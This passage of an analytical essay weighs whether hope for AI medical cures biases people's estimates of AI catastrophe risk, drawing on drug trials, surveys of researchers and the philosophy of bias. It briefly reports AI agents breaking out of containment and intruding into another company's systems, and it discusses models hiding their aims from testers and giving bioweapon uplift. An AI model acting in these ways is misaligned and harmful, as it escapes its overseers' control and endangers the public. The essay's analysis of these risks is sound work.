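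Others think Amodei is too cautious. A commenter in *Dario Amodei — Machines of Loving Grace*, an online discussion of the essay, objected that he assumes AI will remain only somewhat smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, without explaining why progress would stop there. Amodei had already addressed this in a footnote, saying that AI will probably help build better AI, but that extra intelligence brings smaller and smaller returns.

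If this commenter is right, both the cures and the danger will arrive sooner. If the biologists are right, the cures will arrive later, but the danger won't necessarily, because slow trials delay drugs and don't restrain an AI that has escaped. In the formula, slow trials lower P(cures, given both) but don't change the chance of losing control. If medicine will move slowly, then, the case for taking the risk is weaker, since people would run the same danger for a more distant benefit.

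### Could narrow tools do it?

Cures might come without strong AI, from programs that do a single job. AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, which helps researchers find drugs that will bind to them. AlphaGenome, also from Google DeepMind, reads up to a million letters of DNA and predicts how they affect gene activity, including the effect of changing one letter. Neither program makes plans or can decide to resist being switched off. Someone who expects cures from tools like these can consistently say that the tools will never take over the world.

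But these programs answer questions that scientists put to them. They don't work out which of the many changes in an ageing body cause the others, or design a treatment that corrects several at once and check that it is safe over thirty years. People using a hundred such tools might eventually end ageing, but they would still have to do most of the thinking themselves and wait for the safety results. Narrow tools therefore give little reason to expect an end to ageing within years. Amodei calls AlphaFold "a narrow tool in a narrow domain" and treats it as proof that AI can beat human experts at a biological problem, not as the technology that will fulfil his predictions.

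Rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is a good test of how far narrow AI tools can go. The disease gradually scars the lungs, mostly in older people. *Pulmonary Fibroblast Heterogeneity and Functional Remodeling in Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* lists three approved drugs, all of which only slow it. Insilico Medicine used one AI program to pick out the protein TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it, according to the company's *Insilico Initiates Phase III Clinical Trial for Rentosertib* (2026). *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that finding the target and choosing the molecule took about 18 months.

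Testing has taken much longer than the year and a half it took to design the drug. Human trials had begun by early 2022, and the first patient in the final trial received a dose in September 2026. That trial's lead investigator told Insilico Medicine (2026) that approval would take three to four years from the start of the trial if all went well, which would bring testing to about eight years in total.

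### What the lung trial found

In *A generative AI-discovered TNIK inhibitor for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis*, Xu, Ren and colleagues (2025) report a trial, mainly of safety, in which 71 patients received one of three dosing schedules or a placebo for 12 weeks. Between 72% and 83% of patients in the treated groups had an adverse event, compared with 71% on placebo. Seven patients stopped treatment because of liver damage, and four of them were also taking an existing drug for the disease, according to The Next Web's *Insilico says its AI-designed lung drug lowered biological age markers*.

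The researchers also measured how much air patients could force out after a deep breath. The average rose by 98 millilitres among the 18 who took 60 mg once a day and fell by 20 among the 17 on placebo. A rough calculation from the published figures gives a difference of 119 millilitres, with a 95% interval that just includes zero, so chance could still explain it. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* describes the quality-of-life results as "largely inconclusive". The final trial should give a clearer answer. The plan is to follow 320 patients at 47 Chinese centres for a year, according to Excélsior's *Medicamento descubierto por IA entra en ensayo de Fase III*.

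### Six clocks and 42 patients

Insilico also claims that rentosertib may act on ageing itself. *AI Meets IPF*, the company's own account, says Insilico chose TNIK partly because the protein is linked to ageing. To look for an effect, researchers used proteomic ageing clocks. *Proteomic aging clocks in epidemiological studies* (Xiao, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes these as models that estimate a person's biological age from many proteins. If a clock reads 65 for a man of 68, his blood resembles that of a typical 65-year-old.

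The analysis covered 42 of the 71 patients. After four weeks, clocks trained to predict people's ages rated those on 30 mg twice a day as 2.7 to 3.5 years younger than expected. The Next Web quotes Insilico's founder, Alex Zhavoronkov, as saying that three extra years for everyone would amount to more lifetimes than humanity has lost in all its wars. His arithmetic is right, but a clock reading three years lower doesn't mean the patient will live three years longer.

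The referees' reports and the replies to them, published with *Integration of proteomic aging clocks in a phase 2a clinical trial* (2026), show how fragile the result is:

- The disease itself changes proteins in the blood, so healthier lungs could make a patient look younger without slowing ageing anywhere else.
- Each group had only about ten patients, and the analysis left out those who had quit because of severe side effects.
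- On many of the clocks, the effect had partly faded by week 12.
- The patients whose lungs improved most were on 60 mg once a day, and clocks trained to predict death did not pick up a benefit in that group.

The researchers argued that the last result, together with a weak link between patients' lung function and their clock readings, points to an effect beyond the lungs. With so few patients, the apparent effect could just as easily be noise. They agreed to call the findings a basis for further studies and said that a firm claim about ageing would need trials in people without the disease.

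Six clocks from six research groups all showed treated patients as younger, which impressed the Nobel laureate Michael Levitt. But all six used blood from the same 42 people, so the matching results can't rule out an unlucky sample or an effect of healthier lungs. Even Fight Aging!, a site that campaigns for longer lives and would presumably welcome good news, sees a more basic problem. Its *What Can Be Learned About Aging Clocks from Existing Clinical Trial Data* explains that nobody has worked out how the clocks relate to the causes of ageing, so it's impossible to say in advance whether a clock will overstate or understate a treatment's effect.

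### Other drugs and a disputed enzyme

As of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026). The closest to approval was zasocitinib, with a decision due in early 2027. Whether it qualifies depends on what counts as AI, because its inventors combined machine learning with physics-based simulations.

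AI may be improving drugs' chances of getting through trials. PYMNTS's *AI Drug Developers Post Higher Trial Success as Deals Hit $46 Billion* reports that 45% of drugs from companies built around AI get through phase 2, where most drugs fail, compared with 29% across the industry. The data are limited, and these companies may have picked easier targets. The FDA's general figures imply that about 6% of drugs entering human trials get through all three phases. A phase 2 improvement as large as the one reported would raise that to only about 10%.

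Individual successes are very small so far. Insilico Medicine (2026) announced that 40% of mesothelioma patients responded to the highest dose of another AI-designed drug, but that was two patients out of five. Insilico Medicine's *Establishing Local R&D Loop in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported the first human test of an AI-designed painkiller, with Zhavoronkov himself as the only volunteer.

General-purpose AI is closer to what Amodei had in mind, and his company gave an example in September 2026. Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* describes how Anthropic's biologists asked Claude, its AI model, to search a huge DNA database for interesting versions of an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. About 950 AI agents worked for 21 hours, and one found a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an odd-looking enzyme. The arrangement resembles CRISPR,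 so Amodei suspected it was a new way to edit genes. Anthropic said such a search can take an experienced scientist weeks or months.

Nobody yet knows what the newly found system does. Aaron Engelhart, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, called the results interesting but preliminary and said they don't demonstrate gene editing. Finding out will still take slow laboratory work, which fits Amodei's own account of what holds biology back.

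Mario Rodríguez Mestre, of the University of Copenhagen, then said that his team had been studying the same system for four years and had shared key findings with Claude while using it for their work. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), he suggested that the company might have trained later models on those findings. Anthropic replied that it had not trained Claude on any users' transcripts. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* found no established evidence that the company had used his work. If Claude found the pattern unaided, that is still evidence of its ability, even though Mestre discovered it first. But if his findings reached the model, the episode is weak evidence of what AI can discover by itself.

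### The same skills can make weapons

A strong AI that obeys its users can still kill people if a user asks it to. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic scientific training to make biological or similar weapons. In one Anthropic test, people wrote plans for obtaining a biological weapon, and those who used the model without its safeguards scored about two and a half times as high as those who had only the internet. That July OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a beginner cause severe harm.

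An attacker with a good plan still has to grow and handle the organism, so the slow laboratory work that frustrates Amodei offers some protection here. But the attacker needs only an organism that spreads and kills, whereas a doctor needs a treatment that works and does little harm. An AI that could guide a beginner through the difficult laboratory steps of making a cure could probably also guide them through the steps of making a weapon.

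Narrow AI tools also carry risks. TechRadar's *A human subject has been injected with an AI-designed virus* (2026) reports that the company Radical Numerics used AI to redesign a virus that attacks bacteria, and that doctors gave it to a patient whose infection had resisted antibiotics and every available virus of this kind. The company hasn't disclosed the outcome. Its founders had worked on Evo, a family of AI models that write DNA. Of 285 virus genomes that laboratories built from an Evo model's designs, 16 produced working viruses. In the newer project, which changed only the part of the virus that grips the bacterium, about 70% of designs with 11 to 15 changes worked.

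Someone might use similar methods to adapt a virus to human cells. Evo 2's developers excluded viruses that infect people, animals and plants from its training data, but they published the model, so others can try to train it on those viruses. A person who relies on narrow AI can therefore dismiss the risk of it taking over, but not the risk of someone using it to start an epidemic.

### Strong AI under control

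The other consistent way to expect an end to ageing and feel safe is to argue that people will align a strong AI. Supporters can point out that researchers can study today's models closely, companies can correct faults as they appear, and AI can help with safety research. These are real reasons, but the July break-out by OpenAI's agents shows that companies don't yet reliably contain the systems they have. A virtual biologist would need more freedom than most software, including access to laboratories and months of work without close supervision. People could make it safer by insisting on approving every experiment, but they would have to understand each one, and the work would go at their pace.

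A more modest argument is that AI might become good enough to cure ageing before it becomes good enough to overpower people. Companies could then stop at that level and use it for medicine. This is possible, since nobody knows how much intelligence either task requires. But so far AI has improved faster at working with computers than at healing bodies. By the autumn of 2026, AI agents had already broken into another company's systems, while no AI-designed drug had won full approval in the United States. An AI can see the results of its work on software in seconds, while the effects of a treatment on the human body can take years to appear, so there is some reason to expect the dangerous skills to come first.

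## Do those who hope most from AI fear it least?

An expert who expects AI to become very capable can feel both hope and fear without contradiction, and surveys of AI researchers suggest that many do. Grace and colleagues, whose 2023 survey supplied some of the forecast dates discussed earlier, also asked how advanced AI would affect humanity. They contacted everyone they could reach who had published at six leading AI venues the year before, and 2,778 people, about 15%, replied.

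Nearly all respondents answered a question about a hypothetical future in which machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. They divided 100 percentage points among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from extremely good to extremely bad, with human extinction as the example of the worst. Sixty-eight percent gave more points to good outcomes than to bad ones, but 48% of these optimists put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5% or more.

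Among all respondents the share was 58%, so it must have been about 78% among those who weren't optimists. Hopeful researchers were therefore less afraid on average, like the hopeful members of the German public described earlier. But the question guarantees some of this, because respondents divide 100 points among the possible outcomes, and someone who gives 60 to good ones has only 40 left for everything else. The question also measures how likely people think a good outcome is, not how good they think it would be or how much they want it.

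The survey included a separate question about extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, and the answers to it didn't have to add up to a fixed total. Grace and colleagues compared groups of researchers on both questions.

| Researchers | Median chance of an extremely good outcome | Median chance of extinction or similar |
|---|---|---|
| In industry | 12.75% | 5% |
| In universities | 10% | 5% |
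| First degree in Asia | 15% | 10% |
| First degree in North America | 10% | 5% |
| Had thought about the issue a lot | 15% | 9% |
| Had thought about it little | 10% | 5% |

In each pair, the group that saw a better chance of an extremely good outcome feared extinction at least as much as the other group. This counts against the idea that hope reduces fear. Researchers in industry, who tend to have a larger financial stake in AI, were more hopeful but no less worried. But these are group medians, so the most hopeful people within each group could still have been the least afraid.

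### Does thinking about AI make people gloomier?

The last pair in the table is harder to interpret because the survey's preprint contradicts itself. In one of its tables, people who had thought a lot about the effects of smarter-than-human machines were far gloomier than those who had thought little. Of the first group, 71% gave an extremely bad outcome more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of the second. For an extremely good outcome, the figures were 41% and 68%.

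Another table gives both groups a median of 5% for an extremely bad outcome, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered above 10%. That table also shows the people who had thought more as more hopeful, at 15% against 10%. The first table is also hard to reconcile with the whole sample, in which only 38% of respondents gave an extremely bad outcome a chance of 10% or more.

The extinction question supports part of the first table, because the median answer was again higher among people who had thought a lot about AI. It is reasonable to conclude that they were somewhat more worried, but not that they were less hopeful. Grace and colleagues also warn that the worry may have come before the thinking. Thinking about a subject presumably improves people's predictions, but people who already fear AI have more reason to think about it, so this result doesn't prove that thinking about AI makes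 people more worried.

### Later surveys

All these answers are now three years old. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) describes the next round of the survey, which AI Impacts carried out in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 researchers in it gave a median estimate of 10% for extinction or a similar loss of power, up from 5% a year earlier. They also saw an even chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply by 2042, instead of 2047.

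Opinion probably changed less than the doubled median suggests. The average estimate rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%, and because many people answer in round numbers, a small shift can move the median from 5% to 10%. The survey was also completed before OpenAI's agents broke out in July 2026. According to Portfolio, the survey's organisers think it under-represents researchers at the leading AI companies, who now publish less at the venues it draws names from. This gap matters because these are the researchers critics most often suspect of being carried away by hope.

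Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports on a small, more recent poll from October 2026, in which the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had written or contributed to papers on AI. Of these, 48.5% expected AI's long-term effect on humanity to be fairly or very good, but about 64% found it at least somewhat plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years.

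If about 50 people were hopeful and 65 thought the risk plausible, at least 12 of the hopeful people, roughly a quarter, must also have thought the risk plausible. The true number could be much higher. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, appears to describe the same poll and reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. Only about 29% of the people Cybernews questioned expected AI's long-term effect to be bad, so if this is the same poll, some of those who favoured slowing or stopping weren't pessimists. But most of the people who favoured it could still have come from the half who weren't hopeful.

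These surveys also don't show how much danger researchers would accept. Grace and colleagues came closest when they asked researchers which pace of AI progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. About 38% chose a faster pace, 35% a slower one and 27% the current one. But as the earlier example of the sick man shows, someone can want faster progress whether they think the danger is low or high.

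### People with something to gain

Surveys of researchers reveal little about personal stakes, but some people with personal reasons to want cures have called for slower AI development. The computer scientist Emma Pierson, who could benefit directly from a cure for cancer, argued for it in The Atlantic in June 2026. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that doctors later learned to cure, called for a slowdown three months later.

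Johnson, the "Don't Die" founder with an incurable autoimmune disease, has two reasons to want better AI. He hopes for a cure, and he is training AI agents on his brain and personality, Fried and Mills report. He is "open to continuation in a variety of forms" if his body fails, though he would much rather go on living as he is. When Fried and Mills asked whether he was comfortable with a few AI executives deciding the fate of the world, he answered that people have always improvised and acted at the last moment, and that humanity is "pretty resilient" and "might be able to pull this one off".

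That sounds a little more hopeful than his claim that nobody knows enough to predict utopia or extinction, but it isn't a risk estimate. His refusal to trust his health to AI isn't one either. He complained that today's systems make stupid mistakes, but a person can think current AI too unreliable to choose his pills and still expect a later AI to cure or kill him.

These people also have more to lose than the sick man in the earlier example, even if they are ill or at risk of illness. He had two years to live, while Johnson hopes for at least thirty more. By the rule used in that example, someone with thirty years left who would gain ten months from faster development should accept a risk of only 10/370, or about 3%, compared with 29% for the sick man. Someone who expected to gain centuries should accept far more risk.

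Three well-known people are a poor sample, because all of them work in or close to technology and had heard the arguments about catastrophe before most patients did. A retired bus driver with motor neurone disease may want AI as fast as possible and never have heard of alignment, but he is unlikely to be asked to write an essay about his views. The cases show that someone can want a cure and also want to slow down, but they show little else.

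### The researchers who smoke

The most vivid story on the other side comes from Sankar, Palantir's CTO, who claimed on CBS's *Face the Nation* on 11 October 2026 that AI researchers have taken up smoking. IBTimes Australia's *Palantir CTO Says AI Researchers Are Taking Up Smoking* quotes him as saying that they smoke to show other researchers how much they believe in AI. He imagined one of them explaining that AI would cure cancer, so "I'm showing you my chips are all in."

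Sankar named none of these researchers, and Adevărul's *Unii cercetători AI s-au apucat de fumat*, which draws on a report in Fortune, notes that nobody knows how many there are. Some related evidence suggests that nicotine has returned to a few Silicon Valley offices. Some start-up founders smoke partly to make professional contacts, and Palantir itself gives free nicotine pouches to employees over 21. Avi Schiffmann, who runs a company that makes a wearable AI device, had earlier told Business Insider that by the time people get lung cancer, "our AI robots are supposed to have cured that." He may have been joking, and he is a founder rather than a researcher, so his remark doesn't confirm Sankar's story, which is still hearsay.

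Many people who repeated Sankar's remark online missed that he was complaining. He called the mood in Silicon Valley a "mass psychosis", meaning both the hope and the fear that AI inspires. NDTV's *Researchers Have Started Smoking As They Believe AI Will Cure Cancer* quotes him as saying that the "doomsdayers have basically been wrong", for instance about mass unemployment. In Outlook India's *AI Researchers Have Started Smoking, Believing AI Will Cure Cancer*, he argues that the promise of utopia and the threat of extinction both leave ordinary people with no say in what happens. He thinks people have a great deal of control over how they use AI.

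Sankar's employer, Palantir, sells today's AI software to companies, the American military and intelligence agencies, and it benefits if customers regard people who predict either doom or paradise from AI as cranks. That doesn't make him wrong, but it is a reason to want the names of the people he is describing before believing him.

Even if the story is true, it tells us little about whether hope leads people to discount AI's risks. A smoker who counts on a cure for cancer expects a lot from AI in medicine, and may be badly mistaken, especially since smoking also causes heart disease and damages the lungs. But he could still think catastrophe quite likely. In fact, because lung cancer usually takes decades to appear, a researcher who expected AI to kill everyone within ten years would have as little reason to worry about it as one who expected a cure.

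Smoking as a signal is even harder to interpret. If researchers smoke to impress their colleagues, the habit shows what they want others to think they believe. Smoking alone and telling nobody would be better evidence of a researcher's private beliefs.

### What a direct test would need

Researchers could directly test whether a personal stake changes people's view of the danger by surveying a large group of middle-aged and older people every six months about AI and their health. When some fell ill, researchers could compare how much their answers about AI changed with the change among similar people who stayed well over the same period.

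The comparison matters because AI is so often in the news. Suppose that people who fall ill lower their average estimate of the chance of catastrophe from 12% to 9%. Meanwhile an AI system escapes from a laboratory, and people who stay well raise theirs from 12% to 13%. The effect of the illness is then

(9 − 12) − (13 − 12) = −4 percentage points,

and not the three points that the ill people's answers suggest by themselves.

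Interviewers should ask separately how large people think the risk is and how much risk they would accept. They could use the question about a hundred civilisations suggested earlier for the estimate, and a threshold question like those in the patient studies for the tolerance. They should vary which question comes first, since someone who has just accepted a 20% risk may feel some pressure to say that the real risk is lower.

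The interview should begin with an open question, such as what comes to mind when the person thinks about AI in twenty years. If she stops mentioning danger in her answer but still says "10%" when asked for a figure, she thinks the danger is as likely as before and is just paying less attention to it. Questions about nuclear war and pandemics would help too, because a diagnosis can make someone more pessimistic or optimistic about everything.

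| Change in those who fall ill, compared with those who stay well | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| Lower estimate of the danger from AI, other dangers unchanged | Hope for a cure has lowered the estimate |
| Estimates of all dangers move together | A change of mood |
| Same estimate, higher tolerance | They have less to lose, or more to gain |
| Same estimate and tolerance, but they mention danger less often | A change of attention |

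The first row would be more convincing if the fall were larger among people whose disease has no good treatment, since they need AI most. The researchers would also have to ask what people had read, in case a diagnosis led them to real evidence about AI safety.

The wording should stay the same throughout, because small changes can greatly affect the answers. Grace and colleagues cite a study in which college graduates' estimates of extinction risk from AI differed nearly a million-fold depending on how the researchers asked. Those who first saw the odds of other rare events gave much lower figures. If the format stays the same, any error it causes should affect a person's first and second answers alike, and should mostly cancel out when the two are compared.

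### How many people would it take?

Estimates of AI risk vary so much that a small study would probably miss the effect. In the 2023 survey, the answers to the extinction question had a standard deviation of about 23 percentage points. Suppose that the public's answers vary as much, and that a person's answers before and after an illness have a correlation of 0.6, which is a guess. The standard deviation of the change is then

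23 × √(2 × (1 − 0.6)) ≈ 21 points.

To have an 80% chance of detecting an average change of d points at the usual level of significance, with a much larger group of healthy people for comparison, the study needs roughly

n = (2.8 × 21 / d)²

people who fall ill. A fall from 10% to 3%, like the sick man's in the earlier example, would take about 70. A fall from 10% to 7%, closer to what the laboratory experiments suggest, would take about 380. If one in a hundred older people gets cancer each year, a group of 20,000 would include about 400 new patients after two years. Some would become too ill to answer, though, and those who carried on might be the more hopeful ones.

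Most AI researchers are too young for such a study to rely on their own diagnoses. Among 1,580 of them, perhaps one or two would get cancer in a year. Using their parents' diagnoses would yield more cases. If each researcher has two living parents of about sixty, and each parent has a 1% chance of a diagnosis in a given year, about 32 researchers a year would learn that a parent has cancer. It would take a little over two years to gather enough cases to detect the large effect, and about twelve years to detect the small one.

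AI Impacts' *FAQ* lists four rounds of its survey between 2016 and 2024, so much of what such a study needs already exists. However, each round has invited the people who published in a particular year and hasn't set out to follow the same individuals. Adding questions about age, health and parents' health to the next round would take little work. The answers would show whether researchers with a seriously ill parent give lower estimates of AI risk than colleagues of the same age, but showing that the estimates fell after the illness began would require surveying the same people again.

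## Does a hopeful motive make a belief about risk wrong?

A belief can come from hope and still be true. Rejecting a claim only because of where it came from is what philosophers call the genetic fallacy. "You only think AI is safe because you want to live for ever" is therefore no evidence that AI is dangerous. Similarly, if a survey showed that people lower their estimates of AI risk when they fall ill, the result would not be evidence about how risky AI is.

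The writer C. S. Lewis complained in 1941 that people had begun to explain why their opponents were wrong without first showing that they were. He called the habit Bulverism, after an imaginary Ezekiel Bulver. At the age of five, Bulver hears his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply that he only says so because he is a man. The boy concludes that "refutation is no necessary part of argument". Lewis gave the example of a man who believes he has a large bank balance. The only way to find out whether this is wishful thinking is to do the sum. The man's wishes matter only if the sum shows he is wrong, in which case they may explain his mistake.

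In 1998 Bostrom replied to Yudkowsky that some very intelligent people are wicked. This was the kind of argument Lewis wanted, because its strength doesn't depend on what Yudkowsky hoped for. The charge that people assume AI will be strong when they predict cures but weak when they assess danger doesn't depend on motives either.

Lewis's advice is harder to follow here because most people can't check the technical case for or against an AI catastrophe. They rely on the word of others, and then motives do matter. If a researcher who is seriously ill publishes an argument that AI is safe, readers can examine it without knowing anything about his health. If he only says that the chance of catastrophe is "about 3%", they are relying on his judgement, and his wish for a cure is a reason to trust it less, though not a reason to believe the opposite. A legislator who decides that his estimate is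 worthless should go back to whatever she thought before she heard it, rather than raise her own estimate to 30%.

### When the origin of a belief matters

People can also wonder about the origins of their own beliefs. In 1961 the philosopher G. A. Cohen chose to study at Oxford rather than Harvard. He later noticed that Oxford-trained philosophers of his generation mostly accepted the analytic/synthetic distinction, which separates statements that are true by meaning alone ("bachelors are unmarried") from those that depend on facts about the world. Harvard-trained philosophers of his generation mostly rejected it, though both groups knew the same arguments. Cohen accepted the distinction, and it disturbed him that he probably wouldn't have if he had gone to Harvard.

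One reply is that Cohen either has good reasons for his belief or he doesn't, and his choice of university doesn't affect which is true. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin thought that someone in this position could count himself lucky to have had the right upbringing. Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, rejects this reply because it would let people ignore even the clearest signs that they had made a mistake. Someone who learns that a hypnotist made her believe that Portland is the capital of Maine should start to doubt it, even though the hypnosis has no bearing on which city is the capital.

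But everyone's beliefs have some irrelevant causes, and we can't give up every belief that has them. Vavova uses an imaginary experiment to separate the harmful cases from the harmless ones. You watch a short video and then read some data on whether pets help elderly patients. The data convince you, and you buy your grandmother a dog. The researchers then write that hidden cues in the video made half the participants read the data in a particular way, and that they can't tell you which half you were in.

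You should now be less confident. You can't argue that you must have been in the lucky half because pets do help and you believe they do, since that assumes what is in doubt. Like anyone, the experimenter might have seen hidden cues at some time too, but she has no particular reason to think so and needn't worry. Vavova's principle is that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have "good independent reason" to think they are mistaken. A reason is independent if it doesn't rely on the disputed belief or on the arguments for it.

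Applied to hope and AI, this means that a critic who accuses someone of wishful thinking has several things to show:

- The hope affected the estimate. It isn't enough that the person has the hope, since the engineer who decided on technical grounds that alignment is solvable also looks forward to the cures.
- It made the estimate less reliable. A woman who wants a cure so much that she spends a year studying alignment may end up with a better estimate than she had before.
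- The critic's case doesn't assume the answer. "AI is obviously dangerous, so only hope could make you think otherwise" fails here, just as "AI is safe, so my hope did no harm" does.
- There is some indication of which way the hope moved the estimate, and how far. Otherwise the person can't know how to correct it.

The case against the sick man meets all these conditions. His estimate fell from 10% to 3% after his diagnosis, with no relevant news, so he should return to about 10%. Most accusations are weaker. Suppose another man has always said 3%, and learns there is an even chance that hope lowered his figure from 10%. He can't tell whether his evidence supports 3% or 10%, so he should settle near the average, 6.5%. If he knows only that people's estimates generally lean towards what they want, he should change his figure less. In the experiments on likelihood judgements, this effect multiplied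 the odds by about 1.2 to 1.5. Correcting for an effect of that size would raise a 3% estimate to between 3.6% and 4.4%.

### Is it only disagreement?

White (2010), in *You just believe that because*, is more sceptical of such arguments. According to Vavova, he thinks that learning about an irrelevant influence is worrying only because of something else it reveals, such as disagreement. On this view, Cohen should be troubled that able philosophers at Harvard, who know what he knows, think he is wrong. Similarly, a hopeful AI researcher should take seriously the fears of many well-informed colleagues, but his own hope gives him no further reason to doubt his belief.

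Vavova replies that people can have reason to distrust a belief that nobody disputes. If a dictator had brainwashed a whole country, the lack of dissent would be no reason to trust what its people believed. This matters for AI because people on both sides want it to turn out safe. That wish could lower everyone's estimate of the risk at once, leaving no disagreement to reveal the bias.

White also worries that if people could keep a belief only when they had independent proof of their own reliability, they could keep almost none, because any proof would rely on other beliefs. Vavova's principle avoids this by requiring a positive reason to suspect a mistake. Under that principle, a hopeful person doesn't have to prove that hope never influenced his estimate, which nobody could do.

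Some philosophers think that the same evidence can reasonably support more than one conclusion, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ so much that this may seem true of them. If so, someone who puts the risk at 3% and someone who puts it at 30% might both be reasonable. Even then, as Vavova points out, a person can fail by his own standards. If he normally wants to see experiments before he believes a prediction, but believes a cure is coming because of a podcast, the fact that other standards are also reasonable doesn't excuse him.

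Many cases will fall between clear bias and harmless influence. In *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, Yarandi calls these gray cases, in which a person who learns of an irrelevant influence on a belief has reason to worry but not enough reason to give the belief up. He argues that the person still has a practical reason to address the worry. For someone who hopes for a cure from AI, the obvious step is to check their estimate of its risks.

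### The same charge against the worried

Critics also question the motives of people who predict an AI catastrophe. They say these people enjoy the drama, want to feel that they are saving the world, or need a frightening story to raise money. Sankar's complaint about Silicon Valley applied to both the hopeful and the worried.

The same conditions apply when a critic says that a campaigner overestimates the risk because she enjoys feeling important. He needs a reason to think that the enjoyment raised her estimate, and that reason can't be an assumption that AI is safe. For example, Coxon's resignation from Anthropic brought him public attention, but someone who sincerely believed that his employer might kill everyone would probably have resigned too.

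We also can't tell which way a person's motives push them just by knowing which side they are on. A campaigner who warns about AI risk may like being important, but she also wants to live, which gives her a reason to hope she is wrong. The head of an AI company may want investors to think his product is safe, but may also like them to think it is powerful enough to be dangerous.

Suppose both charges hold equally well. A hopeful man puts the chance of catastrophe at 3% and a worried woman puts it at 40%. Each accepts that a wish has shifted their odds by a factor of 1.5, which is at the top of the range from the experiments.

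| | Before correction | After correction |
|---|---|---|
| Hopeful man | 3% | 4.4% |
| Worried woman | 40% | 31% |
| Midpoint of their odds | 13% | 13% |

(The midpoint is the square root of the product of the two odds, converted back to a probability.) A bystander who splits the difference this way ends up exactly where he started, because the two corrections cancel. The man and the woman are still about 26 points apart. To get any closer to the truth, they would have to discuss how capable AI will become, whether researchers can detect a system that hides its aims, and how fast safety work is going.

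The two charges of bias would not cancel out if one bias were much larger than the other. That is possible, but the experiments on desirability bias mostly used small prizes, and they don't show whether wanting to be cured distorts estimates of AI risk more than wanting to be important does. Anyone who claims that only the other side is biased needs evidence that compares the two biases.

### Four tests to run on oneself

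People can check their own estimates of AI risk for signs of bias without waiting for an opponent to point them out. Each check can be adapted for people who think the risk is low and for people who think it is high.

| Test | Someone hoping for a cure | Someone campaigning against AI |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate first | Write down the chance of catastrophe before the highest chance you would accept | Write it down before deciding whether to support a ban |
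| Remove the motive | If ordinary medicine cured you tomorrow, would your estimate rise? | If nobody would ever know you had given a warning, would it fall? |
| Swap the claims | Would you believe a forecast of disaster on evidence as thin as this evidence for a cure? | Would you believe a forecast of a cure on evidence as thin as this evidence for disaster? |
| Name the evidence | What discovery would raise your estimate? | What discovery would lower it? |

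Swapping the claims has the best experimental support. In 1984 the psychologists Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston gave students with firm views on the death penalty two studies to judge, one suggesting that it deters murder and one suggesting that it doesn't. Students who received no special instructions ended up with more extreme views, as did students told to be objective. The researchers told a third group to ask themselves whether they would have judged each study the same way if it had found the opposite, and this group's views did not become more extreme. The experiment concerned opinions rather than hopes for a cure, so it is only indirect evidence that the method would work for beliefs about AI.

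People can reasonably act on weak evidence of danger when they wouldn't count on an equally doubtful cure. Someone may buy fire insurance, for example, without expecting a fire. The test should therefore be whether people use the same standard to judge how probable each claim is, not whether they use the same standard to decide what to do about it.

Some related research supports naming in advance the evidence that would change one's mind. Asher Koriat, Sarah Lichtenstein and Baruch Fischhoff found in 1980 that people were less overconfident about their answers to general knowledge questions after writing down reasons the answers might be wrong. Naming a future discovery isn't quite the same, but it also makes people think about how they could be mistaken. A man who puts the risk of catastrophe at 3% might decide that testers would be three times as likely to catch a leading model hiding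 its aims in a world heading for catastrophe as in a safe one. Such a discovery should then raise his estimate to about 8.5%. If he had said in June that a break-out by AI agents would alarm him, and in August called the real one proof that companies catch problems in time, he would have had to explain what had changed his mind.

Writing the estimate first is mostly sensible advice, meant to stop someone from choosing a low figure because he has already decided what he wants to do. The card games and contests described earlier support writing down a probability rather than a prediction, but they didn't test whether it helps to write the estimate before the acceptable limit.

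Imagining the motive gone is also sensible, but it can't prove bias. If ordinary medicine cured the sick man tomorrow, the risk he would accept from AI should fall sharply, but his estimate of that risk shouldn't change. If 3% looks too low when he imagines being well, hope was probably holding it down. But he has to guess how he would feel, and if he is fooling himself about AI, he may fool himself about this too.

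Clearer evidence seems to reduce wishful thinking more than higher stakes do. Mayraz (2011), in *Wishful thinking*, showed people charts of a financial asset's past prices and offered a bonus for predicting a later price accurately. Whatever they predicted, they also received an award that rose with the price for some and fell with it for others. Those who gained from high prices predicted higher prices than those who gained from low ones. The bias was smaller for charts that left people less uncertain, but it did not depend on the amount paid. Nobody can make the future of AI as clear as a price chart, but people can divide the question into parts and start with those that have better evidence, such as how often today's systems deceive their testers. Mayraz didn't test that method, so it too is only a sensible precaution.

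Someone who fails one of these tests may still not know the right figure. The sick man can at least go back to the estimate he gave before his diagnosis. A healthy person who expects to want something from AI one day could write down an estimate now, with the reasons for it, and later check whether any new evidence justifies changing it.
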